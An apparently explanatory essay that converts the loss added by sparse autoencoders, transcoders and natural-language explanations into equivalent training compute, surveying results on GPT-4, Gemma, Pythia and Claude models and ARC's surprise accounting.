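The unit could also be model size or training text instead of compute. The full Chinchilla curve can be used to calculate all three, including how small a model would have the same loss if it trained on the same text, and how little text a model of the same size would need. A compute-optimal model with a loss of 2.00 would have about 16 billion parameters and 800 billion training tokens. The table shows how much of each would remain in an ordinary model with a loss of 2.13.

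| What the developer cuts | Parameters left | Training tokens left | Compute left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both, at the best split | 35% | 29% | 10% |
| Parameters only | 14% | 100% | 14% |
| Training tokens only | 100% | 13% | 13% |

The first row has the lowest compute because it cuts both parameters and data. Cutting only one leaves the two out of balance, so the model needs more compute to reach the same loss. Equivalent parameters are a convenient measure because developers often train several sizes of model on the same text. But "35% of the parameters" and "14% of the parameters" are both correct descriptions of this splice, depending on whether the data is also cut, so a report has to state which case it assumes.

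Earlier checkpoints of the original model, which are copies of the weights that the developer saved during training, are the easiest reference to obtain because they require no new training. They also share the original's architecture, tokenizer and data. The experimenter finds the checkpoint with the same loss as the spliced model and reports how far through training it was saved.

A checkpoint from partway through training is too big for the amount of training it has had. A developer with only a tenth of the full run's compute would have chosen a model with about a third of the parameters and trained it on more text than a checkpoint has seen after using the same compute.

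A checkpoint from early in a long training run has a higher loss than a model could have reached on the same amount of text with a learning-rate schedule of the right length. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the weights, and developers lower it gradually during training. Hoffmann and colleagues found that models reach their best final loss when this schedule matches the length of training. The early checkpoint's learning rate is still high because its schedule was set for the full run.

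Both problems make the explanation look better than it is, because the matching checkpoint comes later in training. In the example, a finished model of the original size would reach 2.13 nats with 13% of the tokens. If the unfinished schedule added 0.03 nats (an invented figure), the matching checkpoint would come 19% of the way through training, almost double the 10% from the compute-optimal curve. Checkpoints can still rank explanations of the same model, as long as its loss fell steadily during training.

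### The curve moves as training improves

The formula assumes that the original model lies on the reference curve, but many released models do not. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, explains that developers train some small models on far more than 20 tokens per parameter because small models are cheaper to run.

On the Epoch AI curve, a model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have a loss of 2.02 nats. A compute-optimal model would reach the same loss with 18% of the compute. If a researcher read the compute for the spliced loss from the curve and divided it by the compute the developer had used, even a perfect explanation would score 18%. The formula avoids this by taking both amounts from the curve.

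Better training methods cause the same problem. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a curve from models trained two years after the original would reach the same loss with an eighth of the compute. A perfect explanation would then score 12.5% against the original's actual compute instead of 100%, and one that should score 10% would score 1.25%. The 95% confidence interval for the halving time is about 5 to 14 months, so the two-year factor could be as low as 3 or as high as 28.

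Taking both amounts from the newer curve would fix this too if new methods saved the same proportion of compute at every scale, because the saving would cancel out. But according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, many past improvements lowered the loss more at larger amounts of compute. Such improvements change the shape of the curve as well as its position, so a researcher who takes both amounts from the same curve would still get different answers from an old curve and a new one.

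Training data changes over time, as training methods do. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with combinations of public methods and public text collections from 2019 to 2025. At their largest budget, $10^{19}$ operations, better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. They had to compare the models on benchmarks because loss on one fixed text collection is not comparable between models trained on different text. A reference family with the right architecture but different training data would have the same problem.

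Recent figures from OpenAI suggest that a curve can go out of date quickly. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November by OpenAI's chief scientist, reports the loss of the company's base models over time, measured as log-perplexity (cross-entropy loss) on held-out text from its own code. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, which evaluates AI systems, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of these 13 models. The lines meet in February 2026. The loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year before then and by about 0.156 afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

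If those rates held for the text in the worked example, a 0.13-nat rise in loss would undo about six years of progress at the old pace but only ten months at the new one.

The faster fall in loss does not by itself show that training methods improved faster, because a developer can also lower the loss by using more compute on the same curve. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, wished for a version of the chart with training compute on the horizontal axis. Steady growth in compute, however, cannot fully explain the faster fall. On a fixed curve, it would remove the same percentage of the reducible loss each year, so the yearly fall in nats would shrink.

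*gw's Shortform* (2026), by a pseudonymous forum user, gives a plausible account in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and extra compute at nearly the same time. If so, the extra compute moved OpenAI along the curve while the research shifted the curve itself.

The record has weaknesses as a measurement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, relays a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the tokenizer change between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and notes that the company admits the test set is small. The tokenizer changed in 2024, so this cannot explain a break in 2026, but it may have distorted the slower trend before the break. The floor is uncertain here too. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing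 proposal*, list this uncertainty among the difficulties that Pachocki acknowledges.

Kaplan responded in December 2026 by publishing Anthropic's record, which also falls over time. Neither company's record could serve as a reference curve for the other's models unless both companies used the same test text and corrected for their tokenizers. Even then, a record by date would not show how much compute each model took to train.

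Anyone reporting a result in this unit therefore has to specify the curve, so that others can check the claim. For example, a complete result would be "10% of the training compute, on a curve fitted to smaller models with the same data, tokenizer and training methods, with a range of 7% to 14%", rather than just "10% of the training compute". Gao and colleagues' 10% for GPT-4 refers to pretraining as OpenAI did it at the time, so a curve from 2026 could give a different figure for the same splice.

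## How much capability do current decompositions lose?

In 2024, Gao and colleagues published the first figure in units of training compute, reporting 10% for GPT-4. They had trained an SAE with 16 million latents on 40 billion tokens of activations from GPT-4's residual stream.

They placed the SAE five-sixths of the way through the network, where they expected many features that were not yet specialised for predicting the next token. The paper gives neither the two losses nor the curve behind the 10% figure, so readers can't recalculate it. The figure is consistent with the other published result, 98.2% loss recovered. If zeroing the residual stream added about 11 nats, splicing in the SAE added about 0.2. On the Chinchilla curve, a rise of 0.2 nats is equivalent to cutting training compute to 10% if the original loss is about 2.16, which is a believable loss for a strong model.

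The result was probably worse than it had to be. The team ran out of compute before the SAE had finished improving. They also found that splicing at later layers of GPT-2 small raised the loss more, so splicing at an earlier layer of GPT-4 might have raised it less.

The short passages probably had the opposite effect. Each was 64 tokens long, and in GPT-2 small, activations later in a passage were harder to reconstruct. The paper also notes that 64 tokens may be too few for GPT-4's most interesting behaviour to appear. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) cites the 10% figure as a reason for concern about SAEs in general, but one splice in one model is weak evidence for a general concern.

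### Would a bigger SAE fix it?

Gao and colleagues also trained many smaller SAEs to see how reconstruction error falls with size. They fitted one curve, $L(C)$, to the lowest error for a given SAE training budget, and another, $L(N)$, to the error of SAEs that had trained until they stopped improving. They trust the second more, because an SAE with more latents has an easier job and comparing errors across sizes is not quite fair. For GPT-4, they extended the second curve to include the number of active latents. With their constants filled in and rounded, it is

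$$L(n,k) = 0.61\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)} + 0.27\,k^{-0.085}$$

where $n$ is the number of latents in the dictionary and $k$ the number active on each token. The first term shrinks as the dictionary grows, and shrinks faster when $k$ is larger. The second term does not contain $n$ at all, so it is a floor that no number of latents can remove. On the scale where 1 is as bad as always guessing the average activation, the floor is 0.20 with 32 active latents and 0.18 with 128. Doubling $k$ lowers it by only 6%. The formula holds only for small $k$, because reconstruction becomes trivial once $k$ approaches the number of dimensions in the activation vector.

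The floor surprised the team, since a large enough SAE can in principle reconstruct anything. They suspect that activations mix components with different amounts of structure, some of them close to random noise. To test this, they trained SAEs on pure noise with the same dimension as GPT-2 small's activations. As the number of latents grew, the error fell with an exponent of −0.04, compared with about −0.26 on the real activations. At those rates, a hundred times as many latents would cut the error by 17% on noise and 70% on GPT-2 small. So the apparent floor may be a part of the activations that SAEs learn extremely slowly.

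If GPT-4 didn't use that part, leaving it out wouldn't reduce capability. There is some evidence against this from a different model, Gemma 2 9B. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) split the error of SAEs at layer 20 into a part that a linear function of the activation can predict and a part it can't. Adding either part back to the SAE's output recovered loss roughly in proportion to the size of that part, so the model was apparently using both.

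Because added loss follows a power law in reconstruction error when only the SAE's size varies, a floor in one implies a floor in the other. As a rough estimate, suppose that the added loss is proportional to the error and that the 16-million-latent SAE lies on the fitted curve. Ten times as many latents would then cut the error by about 10%, and GPT-4's equivalent compute would rise from 10% to 12%. Unlimited latents would raise it to between 16% (for $k = 128$) and 20% (for $k = 32$). A steeper power law would give higher figures, and the real SAE had more room to improve because it had not finished training. Even so, size alone looks unlikely to get an SAE of this kind close to 100%.

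More text may not help much either. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov) found that fresh activations stop improving SAEs early on, and that repeating stored activations works about as well.

At fixed $k$, Gao and colleagues needed more latents to reach the same error on larger models in the GPT-4 family, and the error fell more slowly as they added latents. If this trend continues, an SAE with 16 million latents would have a higher error on a model larger than GPT-4.

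### Bushnaq's estimate

After the GPT-4 result came out, the interpretability researcher Lucius Bushnaq estimated that most SAEs leave a model performing like one trained with 1% to 10% of its compute, or less. He converted the losses reported in papers to compute using the Chinchilla curve, assuming compute-optimal training. The best result he knew of was OpenAI's 10%, and he said he would be quite surprised if anyone had reached 50% on a model that wasn't tiny.

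It was partly a guess because he could not convert most papers' results. Many reported only loss recovered and left out the underlying losses or made them hard to find.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues published enough losses for a check on Gemma-7B. Their two SAEs on the layer 13 residual stream added 0.36 and 0.90 nats to a loss of 2.54. On the Chinchilla curve, these increases are equivalent to cutting training compute to 10% and 0.9% of the original, and on the Epoch AI refit, to 10% and 1.1%. The choice of loss floor hardly matters because 2.54 is well above both curves' floors. Neither curve was fitted to Gemma models, so these figures are rough, but they span almost exactly the range Bushnaq guessed.

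GPT-2 small loses much less capability. Braun and colleagues' conventional SAE raised its loss from 3.139 nats by 0.145, which on the Chinchilla curve is equivalent to keeping 54% of the training compute. Bushnaq allowed for this exception. The same rise in loss undoes much less training in a weak model, so results on small models are a poor guide to how much capability a large one would lose under the same explanation method.

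Some researchers who accepted this way of counting still thought SAEs could be useful for particular tasks. They may be right, but usefulness on those tasks wouldn't show that SAEs explain most of what the model does.

### Several layers at once

All of these figures come from splicing an SAE into a model at a single layer. An SAE at one layer describes what the model has computed by that point, but not how the model computed it. To explain a whole computation, researchers have to replace parts of the model at many layers and trace how the latents at one layer produce those at the next.

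Even small increases in loss could then add up to a large one. Suppose a splice at one layer adds 0.05 nats to the loss of the hypothetical model, which starts at 2.00. On the Chinchilla curve, the spliced model matches one trained with 38% of the original compute. If splices at 18 layers each added 0.05 nats, the loss would rise by 0.9 nats, and the model would match one trained with about 0.014% of the original compute.

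In practice, losses don't simply add when several explanations are inserted, because each one receives activations that earlier ones have distorted. *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports that inserting five SAEs at once gave a cross-entropy of almost 10 nats, compared with 12.45 for uniform guessing over Gemma-7B's vocabulary. Its remedy is to fine-tune the model around the SAEs. Earlier work on circuits instead added the SAEs' errors back in, which restores the model's performance but leaves part of each circuit unexplained.

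*ReSAE* (2026) describes SAEs designed for use at several layers together and reports a much better result. With SAEs at four layers of the open model Pythia-1.4B, the loss rose from 2.260 to 2.398 nats. However, each SAE had 320 active latents per token, while large public suites usually have between 10 and 150. The result is also a best case, because each SAE received the original model's activations instead of those altered by the earlier SAEs. The loss was higher when the SAEs ran in sequence.

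The following compute figures are calculated from the paper's published losses and don't appear in the paper itself. A rise of 0.138 nats is equivalent to training with 24% of the original compute on the Chinchilla curve and 22% on the Epoch AI refit.

Pythia also allows a more direct comparison, because EleutherAI trained every model in the family, from 70 million to 12 billion parameters, on the same text, about 300 billion tokens. For a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on this much text, the full Chinchilla formula predicts a loss of 2.24 nats and the refit predicts 2.27. Both are close to the measured 2.26, though partly by luck, because the formulas were fitted to different text. On either formula, an ordinary model trained on the same text would need about 35% of the parameters, or roughly 500 million, to match the spliced model. It would also need about 35% of the compute, more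 than the 24% figure, because the smaller model still trains on all the text. Anyone could test this estimate by measuring the losses of Pythia's 410-million and 1-billion-parameter models on the text that the paper used.

*ReSAE* found that, for ordinary SAEs, the damage from replacing all four layers was far from the sum of the damage from replacing each layer alone, especially when few latents were active. Readers therefore can't work out from single-layer results how much capability a complete explanation would lose.

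### Replacing every MLP

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) went further and replaced all the MLPs in a model with cross-layer transcoders. Their largest transcoder for a small 18-layer model had 10 million latents, with an average of 88 active per token.

When a transcoder's output replaced that of every MLP in a model, the model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of prompts. The test used only prompts on which the original predicted the next token correctly with less than 80% confidence. This excluded easy tokens, on which the two models would presumably agree more often, so the match rate on ordinary text is probably higher than 50%. However, the test kept the original attention layers, so the transcoder had to reproduce only part of the computation.

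A match rate can't be converted into training compute without more information. Two models can choose the same token but assign it very different probabilities, or choose different tokens even though their probabilities are nearly equal. Running the same prompts through smaller ordinary models would provide a baseline for the 50%. If a model trained with a hundredth of the compute also agreed with the original half the time, the transcoder's result would look poor.

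For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a much more capable model, Ameisen and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million latents, 235 of them active per token. Its reconstruction error was 21.7%, compared with 11.5% for the small model. The transcoder reproduced the larger model's MLPs less accurately even though it had three times as many latents and more of them were active. This is in line with what Gao and colleagues found for SAEs.

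Most of the circuit diagrams that came out of this work rest on a local replacement model. Goodfire's *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism* distinguishes a full replacement model, in which the transcoder's output replaces that of every MLP, from a local one, which adds the reconstruction errors back. Ameisen and colleagues build a local replacement model for one prompt at a time and also freeze the attention patterns. Its output matches the original model's exactly, but this is not evidence of fidelity, because the error terms supply whatever the transcoder missed.

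How much the error terms contribute to the output is informative. Ameisen and colleagues measure this with a replacement score, the share of influence on the output that flows from the prompt entirely through latents rather than starting at an error term. On one example prompt, the cross-layer transcoder scored 0.61 and a set of ordinary transcoders, one per layer, scored 0.37. The explanation can also fail almost completely on unusual text. When they disguised a request for malware with scrambled capitals and spelling, nearly everything active on the scrambled words was an error term, and they couldn't trace where the model's refusal came from.

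Later work has not produced a clearly better figure for full replacement. Barez and colleagues were still citing the 50% match in November 2026. *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) tested the method on an image classifier. Replacing only the late layers kept accuracy close to the original model's, but replacing all layers at all image positions lowered it. Ordinary transcoders did about as well as cross-layer transcoders, whereas Ameisen and colleagues had found cross-layer ones better on every measure.

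Shabalin and Piotrowski questioned whether the learned latents are needed at all. Ameisen and colleagues had reported that keeping only a model's most active neurons worked worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result on Gemma 3 4B before they added their linear correction. The correction reversed the order on KL divergence, so that the neurons did better, both on that model and on the other Gemma, Qwen and Llama models they compared. They show the KL values only in charts, so it's unclear how much capability either kind of replacement loses.

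### Open suites and the published figures

*Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025), one of the largest public collections, provides SAEs and transcoders for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models at five sizes, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. The paper measures the rise in loss on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, a much tougher test of long context than the 64 tokens used for GPT-4. SAEs on the residual stream consistently raised the loss more than those on MLP or attention outputs, even though they missed about the same share of variance. The paper reports these increases only as points on charts.

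The collection includes cross-layer transcoders only for the two smallest models, partly because their size grows with the square of the number of layers. Each transcoder needs weights from every layer to every later one. This method therefore takes the most compute for the largest models, where a complete explanation would matter most.

*Qwen-Scope* (2026) provides SAEs for all layers of seven Qwen models, with 50 or 100 active latents. Six of the seven are base models, so a pretraining curve could apply to them. The seventh, the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5, is the largest of the dense models, and its SAEs come from an instruction-tuned version.

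In the table, an asterisk marks a conversion calculated from published losses using the Chinchilla and Epoch AI curves. These conversions are rough because neither curve was fitted to the model in question. A dash marks a missing figure.

| Model | Site | Method | Active latents per token | Added loss (nats) | Equivalent training compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Residual stream, before layer 6 | SAE (Braun and colleagues) | 69 | 0.145 | 54–56%* |
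| Gemma-7B | Residual stream, layer 13 | SAE (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) | — | 0.36 | 10%* |
| Gemma-7B | Residual stream, layer 13 | SAE (Rajamanoharan and colleagues) | — | 0.90 | about 1%* |
| GPT-4 | Residual stream, five-sixths of the way through | SAE, 16 million latents (Gao and colleagues) | — | — | 10% |
| Pythia-1.4B | Four layers, each SAE given the original activations | *ReSAE* | 320 per layer | 0.138 | 22–24%* |
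| Anthropic's 18-layer model | All MLPs | Cross-layer transcoder, 10 million latents (Ameisen and colleagues) | 88 | — | — |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | All MLPs | Cross-layer transcoder, 30 million latents (Ameisen and colleagues) | 235 | — | — |
| Gemma 3, five sizes | One layer at a time | SAEs and transcoders (McDougall and colleagues) | 10–150 | charts only | — |

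## How much survives when the explanation must be understandable?

Listing an MLP's neurons and weights as its explanation would keep 100% of the model's equivalent training compute but wouldn't help anyone understand the model. A fidelity figure should therefore be reported with a measure of the explanation's complexity.

### Putting a price on complexity

Sparsity is the usual proxy for understandability. Researchers train SAEs with different levels of sparsity, splice each one into the model, and plot the rise in loss against L0, the average number of active latents per token. One kind of SAE beats another if it raises the loss less at every L0. But L0 doesn't account for the size of the dictionary, so an SAE with a separate latent for every activation vector could still score well.

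Description length closes this loophole by counting the bits needed to write the explanation down. For an SAE with $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active, the cost per token is roughly

$$\log_2\binom{n}{k} + kb$$

The first term is the number of bits needed to identify the active latents, and the second is the number needed to record their strengths at $b$ bits each. At 8 bits per number, the conventional GPT-2 small SAE, with 69 active latents out of 46,080, takes about 1,300 bits per token, compared with 6,144 for the original vector of 768 numbers. The end-to-end SAE raised the loss by almost the same amount with fewer than 28 active latents. With a dictionary of the same size, it would take at most 560 bits per token, less than half as many as the conventional SAE.

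The dictionary also takes bits to store. Its 46,080 directions contain 35 million numbers, more than a quarter as many as GPT-2 small has weights. The dictionary is stored only once, so its size matters less when the explanation covers more text. Suppose that adding a million numbers to a dictionary, at 16 bits each, lowers the spliced model's loss by 0.01 nats, or 0.0144 bits, per token. The addition saves as many bits as it uses after about 1.1 billion tokens. An SAE with one latent per activation vector never saves as many bits as its dictionary uses, because every new vector needs another entry.

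A short description can still be unreadable, as a compressed file is. A description's length in bits measures how much there is to understand, but not whether a person can understand it.

### Surprise accounting

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that works on the theory of AI alignment, wants to measure an explanation's complexity and its gaps in the same unit. The formula in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* is

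$$\text{total surprise} = \text{surprise of the explanation} + \text{surprise given the explanation}$$

The first term counts the free choices in the explanation, or the coincidences it points out. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour still seems to someone who knows the explanation. Both are in bits, and a lower total is better.

ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. The inputs feed two halves of the circuit, and a final gate combines the results. The circuit looks random, but it outputs TRUE for all 256 possible combinations of inputs. The table shows how the total falls as someone notices more of the structure.

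| What the explanation points out | Surprise of the explanation | Surprise given the explanation | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The final gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| The NOT gates in the two halves also follow a pattern | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Wherever one half has an AND, the other also has an OR | 23 | 0 | 23 |

With no explanation, each TRUE is as unpredictable as a coin flip and carries one bit of surprise. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three out of four random pairs of inputs, so knowing that the final gate is an OR lowers the surprise of each TRUE to $\log_2(4/3)$, or 0.415 bits. Adding the pattern of NOT gates lengthens the explanation by 15 bits and removes 15.08 bits of surprise, a net reduction of only 0.08 bits. But together with the pattern of ANDs and ORs, it shows that the two halves of the circuit always give opposite outputs. One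 half is therefore always TRUE, so the final OR gate always outputs TRUE and no surprise remains.

The shortest description of the circuit's outputs would be "always TRUE", which is accurate but doesn't explain why this circuit behaves that way. Under surprise accounting, the circuit is fixed, and an explanation must show how its structure produces the behaviour.

It also allows the trivial explanation, a list of the network's weights, but every weight adds to the total. If a network has memorised some facts, a lookup table is a good enough explanation unless another one has a lower total. ARC suggests stopping the search once the total matches the amount of optimization that produced the behaviour, because there is then no reason to expect a better explanation. In the example, ARC had built one half of the circuit at random and made the other half its exact negation, so there was no further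 structure to find.

ARC compares the two terms to the length of a mathematical proof and the tightness of the bound it proves. Checking a small network on every input proves its exact accuracy, but the proof is very long. A proof that the accuracy is at least 0% is short and useless. Researchers who understand the network can find proofs between these extremes. ARC doubts that proofs will work for large networks, because a proof has to allow for the worst case in every interaction between parts. It prefers heuristic explanations, which assume that parts are unrelated until someone points out a relationship.

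The post only sketches how an algorithm might find such explanations for a real network, and it gives no total for a language model. So surprise accounting defines a good explanation but provides no figures to compare with the measured losses.

### Decomposing a model and explaining the pieces

Sparsity and description length measure the size of a decomposition, not whether anyone understands its pieces. When researchers splice an SAE into a model, the SAE's encoder computes which latents are active, so the loss is the same whether a person has labelled the latents correctly, incorrectly or not at all.

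The published figures for SAEs and transcoders, including the 10% for GPT-4, therefore describe decompositions that still need explaining. Writing a 15-word label for each of the 16 million latents in GPT-4's SAE would take 240 million words.

Testing the labels requires predicting the latents' activations from the labels alone and replacing the real activations with those predictions. *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) did this for one layer of a small model.

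### Rewriting a layer in English

The model was Pythia-160M, which has 160 million parameters. Paulo and Belrose trained a transcoder to stand in for the MLP in its sixth layer, with 32,768 latents, of which 32 were active on each token. They also gave it a linear shortcut from input to output, which made it more accurate. They then replaced the transcoder's encoder with English explanations:

1. A language model read passages on which a latent was active and wrote one sentence about what they had in common.
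2. Another model, Llama 3 8B, read that sentence and a new passage. It rated from 0 to 10 how active the latent should be on the passage's last token. Paulo and Belrose averaged the possible ratings, weighted by the probability Llama gave each one.
3. They adjusted each latent's predictions by quantile normalization, which keeps the predictions in the same order but gives them the same distribution as the latent's real activations. If a latent is really silent on 99.9% of tokens, for example, this sets all but the highest 0.1% of its predictions to zero.
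4. They kept the 32 strongest predictions for each token, passed them to the transcoder's decoder and let the rest of the model run.

With 10,000 passages and 32,768 latents, this took 327 million predictions. Paulo and Belrose also tested an SAE on the residual stream at the same layer, using 1,000 passages.

With its real activations, the transcoder raised the model's loss to that of an earlier Pythia checkpoint that had seen 25% of the training data. The SAE raised it to that of a checkpoint that had seen about 10%. When all the transcoder's activations were predicted from explanations, the loss matched that of a checkpoint that had seen 10% to 15% of the data. Setting the MLP's output to zero did about as much damage. A predictor that ignored the explanations and called every latent inactive would have done only slightly worse.

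Without quantile normalization, the rewritten model performed like one that had barely been trained. Even with it, explaining a random selection of latents hurt performance more than deleting the MLP's output, although choosing the latents with the best explanations helped. A more exact calibration beat deletion. Paulo and Belrose expect that calibrating on 100,000 passages would come close to this result, but they lacked the resources to check.

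These percentages are shares of the training data for a model of fixed size, so they are not comparable with GPT-4's 10%. Pythia-160M was trained on far more text than is efficient for such a small model, so its loss fell slowly for most of its training. By the full Chinchilla formula, stopping at 25% of the data would raise the original loss of 3.19 nats by only about 0.11, leaving about 64% of the equivalent training compute. Stopping at 10–15% would raise it by 0.16 to 0.20 nats, leaving about 44–52%.

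The conversion is rough because the loss on Paulo and Belrose's passages did not fall steadily during training, so they could not match checkpoints more precisely. But a separate measurement agrees fairly well. Delisle and Tan found that an SAE added 0.159 nats to Pythia-160M's loss, which corresponds to 15% of the training data under the same formula.

The estimates in nats show more clearly where the damage came from. If deleting the MLP's output raises the loss by 0.16 to 0.20 nats and substituting the transcoder raises it by 0.11, the transcoder preserves between a third and a half of what the MLP contributes. Replacing the transcoder's encoder with one-sentence explanations loses nearly all of what the transcoder preserved.

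### Why 99% accuracy is not enough

Paulo and Belrose blame the explanations' low specificity, meaning the share of inactive latents that the predictor correctly calls inactive. Even at 99% specificity, if 32 latents are active on a token, the predictor wrongly calls 1% of the other 32,736 active. That is about 327 false activations (Paulo and Belrose round this to 320), or ten for every real one.

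The observed specificity was about 80%, which would produce about 6,500 false activations per token, or 200 for every real one. The predictor would need a specificity of 99.9% just to get as many real activations as false ones. Quantile normalization removes most of the false activations, but also many of the correct ones.

Larger dictionaries lower reconstruction error but make it harder to predict which latents are active. If 128 of 16 million latents were active on each token, a predictor would need a specificity of 99.9992% to keep false activations from outnumbering real ones. Labels of the same quality can therefore become less useful as the dictionary grows.

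Part of the failure may be due to Llama, which is weak by current standards. A stronger model would probably make better predictions from the same sentences. The explanations could also improve. The model that wrote them was given passages where a latent was active, so it had little evidence of where the latent should be inactive. Paulo and Belrose suggest showing it pairs of similar latents so that it can describe how they differ.

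### One attention head at a time

A one-sentence explanation has little room for detail. Researchers who study a single component by hand can write much longer ones, and a few older results show how well those worked.

The best-known example is the induction head, an attention head that continues repeated sequences. If "Mr. Dursley" appeared earlier and the text now reads "Mrs. Durs", the head attends to what followed the earlier "Durs" and makes "ley" more likely. *Causal scrubbing results on induction heads* tested this standard account in a two-layer model by replacing activations that the account implied didn't matter with activations from unrelated text. On tokens where induction was likely to help, giving the induction heads entirely unrelated text raised the loss from 0.160 to 0.213 nats, and the standard account recovered 35% of that difference.

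The researchers then relaxed the explanation, and each gain in fidelity came mostly from keeping more of the original model. Allowing for how much other heads attend on average to the current and previous tokens raised the score to 62%, and letting the induction heads use the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Letting several earlier heads run unchanged raised it to 91%, but the researchers were unhappy with how little the explanation then claimed. A more specific version scored 86%.

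In *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?*, a forum dialogue between researchers, one participant guessed that strict induction would explain perhaps 10–20% of an induction head's contribution, meaning the loss recovered, relative to mean ablation, if simple code replaced the head. Another participant thought the range was about right, recalling earlier causal scrubbing results rather than making a new measurement. The range is lower than the 35% figure, which came from one small model and from tokens chosen to suit induction.

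The dialogue's best example of a successful explanation comes from *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023), which studies an attention head in layer 10 of GPT-2 small that stops the model from repeating itself. After "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to the earlier "love" and lowers the probability of repeating it, which makes "war" more likely.

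McDougall and colleagues deleted everything the head did except copy suppression and found that this preserved 76.9% of its effect, measured by KL divergence relative to mean ablation, not by loss. The test was fairly lenient because it kept the head's real attention to the 5% of earlier tokens that the model ranked as most likely to come next, so it did not test whether the explanation could predict how strongly the head would attend to each one. Keeping only those tokens, without restricting what the head did with them, preserved 95.2%. The separate parts of the test also preserved more than half of the effect of many other heads, though the full test worked best on this head.

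In a stricter test, the researchers calculated the head's attention using only what it should respond to according to their explanation. The score fell to 25%. It rose to 61% when they allowed for related words, such as "pier" and "Pier", and fitted two extra numbers for every token in the vocabulary. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so this added about 100,000 numbers to the explanation of a head with about 197,000 weights. On a description-length measure, much of the improvement would require a much longer explanation. *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* gives 30–40% for the stricter account.

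Copy suppression may still be the right explanation despite the low score. In most of the worst failures, the head attended most to a capitalised word, which suggested to McDougall and colleagues that it was suppressing copies in cases their formula had missed. They had probably identified what the head does but not fully worked out when it does it, much as Paulo and Belrose's labels failed to show when a latent should stay inactive.

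### From activations to text and back

Newer methods skip the dictionary and describe the whole activation vector in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents one developed at Anthropic, the natural language autoencoder (NLA). An NLA consists of two adapted copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation vector and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, estimates the vector from the description alone. Training rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor.

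They first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude, after which the copies explained 30–40% of the variance in the activations. Further training raised this to 60–80%. For Gemma 3 27B, the share rose from 38% to 71% in a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. These figures cover only the direction of each vector, because the method scales all vectors to the same length.

No one can convert these percentages into lost capability, because the paper doesn't report the loss after splicing the rebuilt vectors into the model. In the closest test, which used a rhyming couplet, the researchers edited a description to mention a mouse instead of a rabbit, then replaced the original vector at one token with the one rebuilt from the edited description. Claude Haiku 3.5 then consistently rhymed with "mouse", but Claude Opus 4.6 did not change its rhyme. Slava Chalnev, who independently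 developed a similar method, calls his results "very lossy" in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles*.

A verbalizer could give a trivial explanation by repeating the passage of text that produced the activation, so that the reconstructor could compute the activation again. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prevent complete copying by using passages longer than the description can be, though some descriptions still quote them. Naming the last token and what might follow it seems to be enough for most of the score. In *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B explained 70% of the variance with full descriptions, and another explained 67% after initial training on only the final paragraph of each summary, which deals with the last token.

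To test whether the descriptions had to be true, the same researchers asked Claude to write false summaries for the initial training, then trained the NLA as usual. This NLA explained 68% of the variance, almost as much as the normal one, even though 99.3% of its claims were implausible. The false summaries still usually quoted the last word correctly, which may have provided much of the useful information. In the normal NLA, the share of claims that were plausible fell from 21% to 7.6% during training, even as reconstruction improved.

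*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in three open models. The source text contradicted or failed to support more than 75% of the claims in descriptions from the NLAs that Anthropic had released for four open models. Even so, another model could use those descriptions to pick the true continuation of a passage from ten candidates at least 96% of the time. One passage gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell. Its description instead gave "Scott Gellell" and "Tracy Ellzell", which share enough letters with the real name to help a reconstructor.

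Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that this is a flaw in the test. A good reconstruction shows that the text contains enough information to identify the activation, but a false sentence can also identify it. The evidence from false summaries supports their argument. However, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French barely hurt reconstruction, so the NLAs were not relying mainly on a hidden code. Deleting true claims also hurt reconstruction more than deleting false ones. The descriptions seem to carry information in their ordinary meaning, though they also contain many errors.

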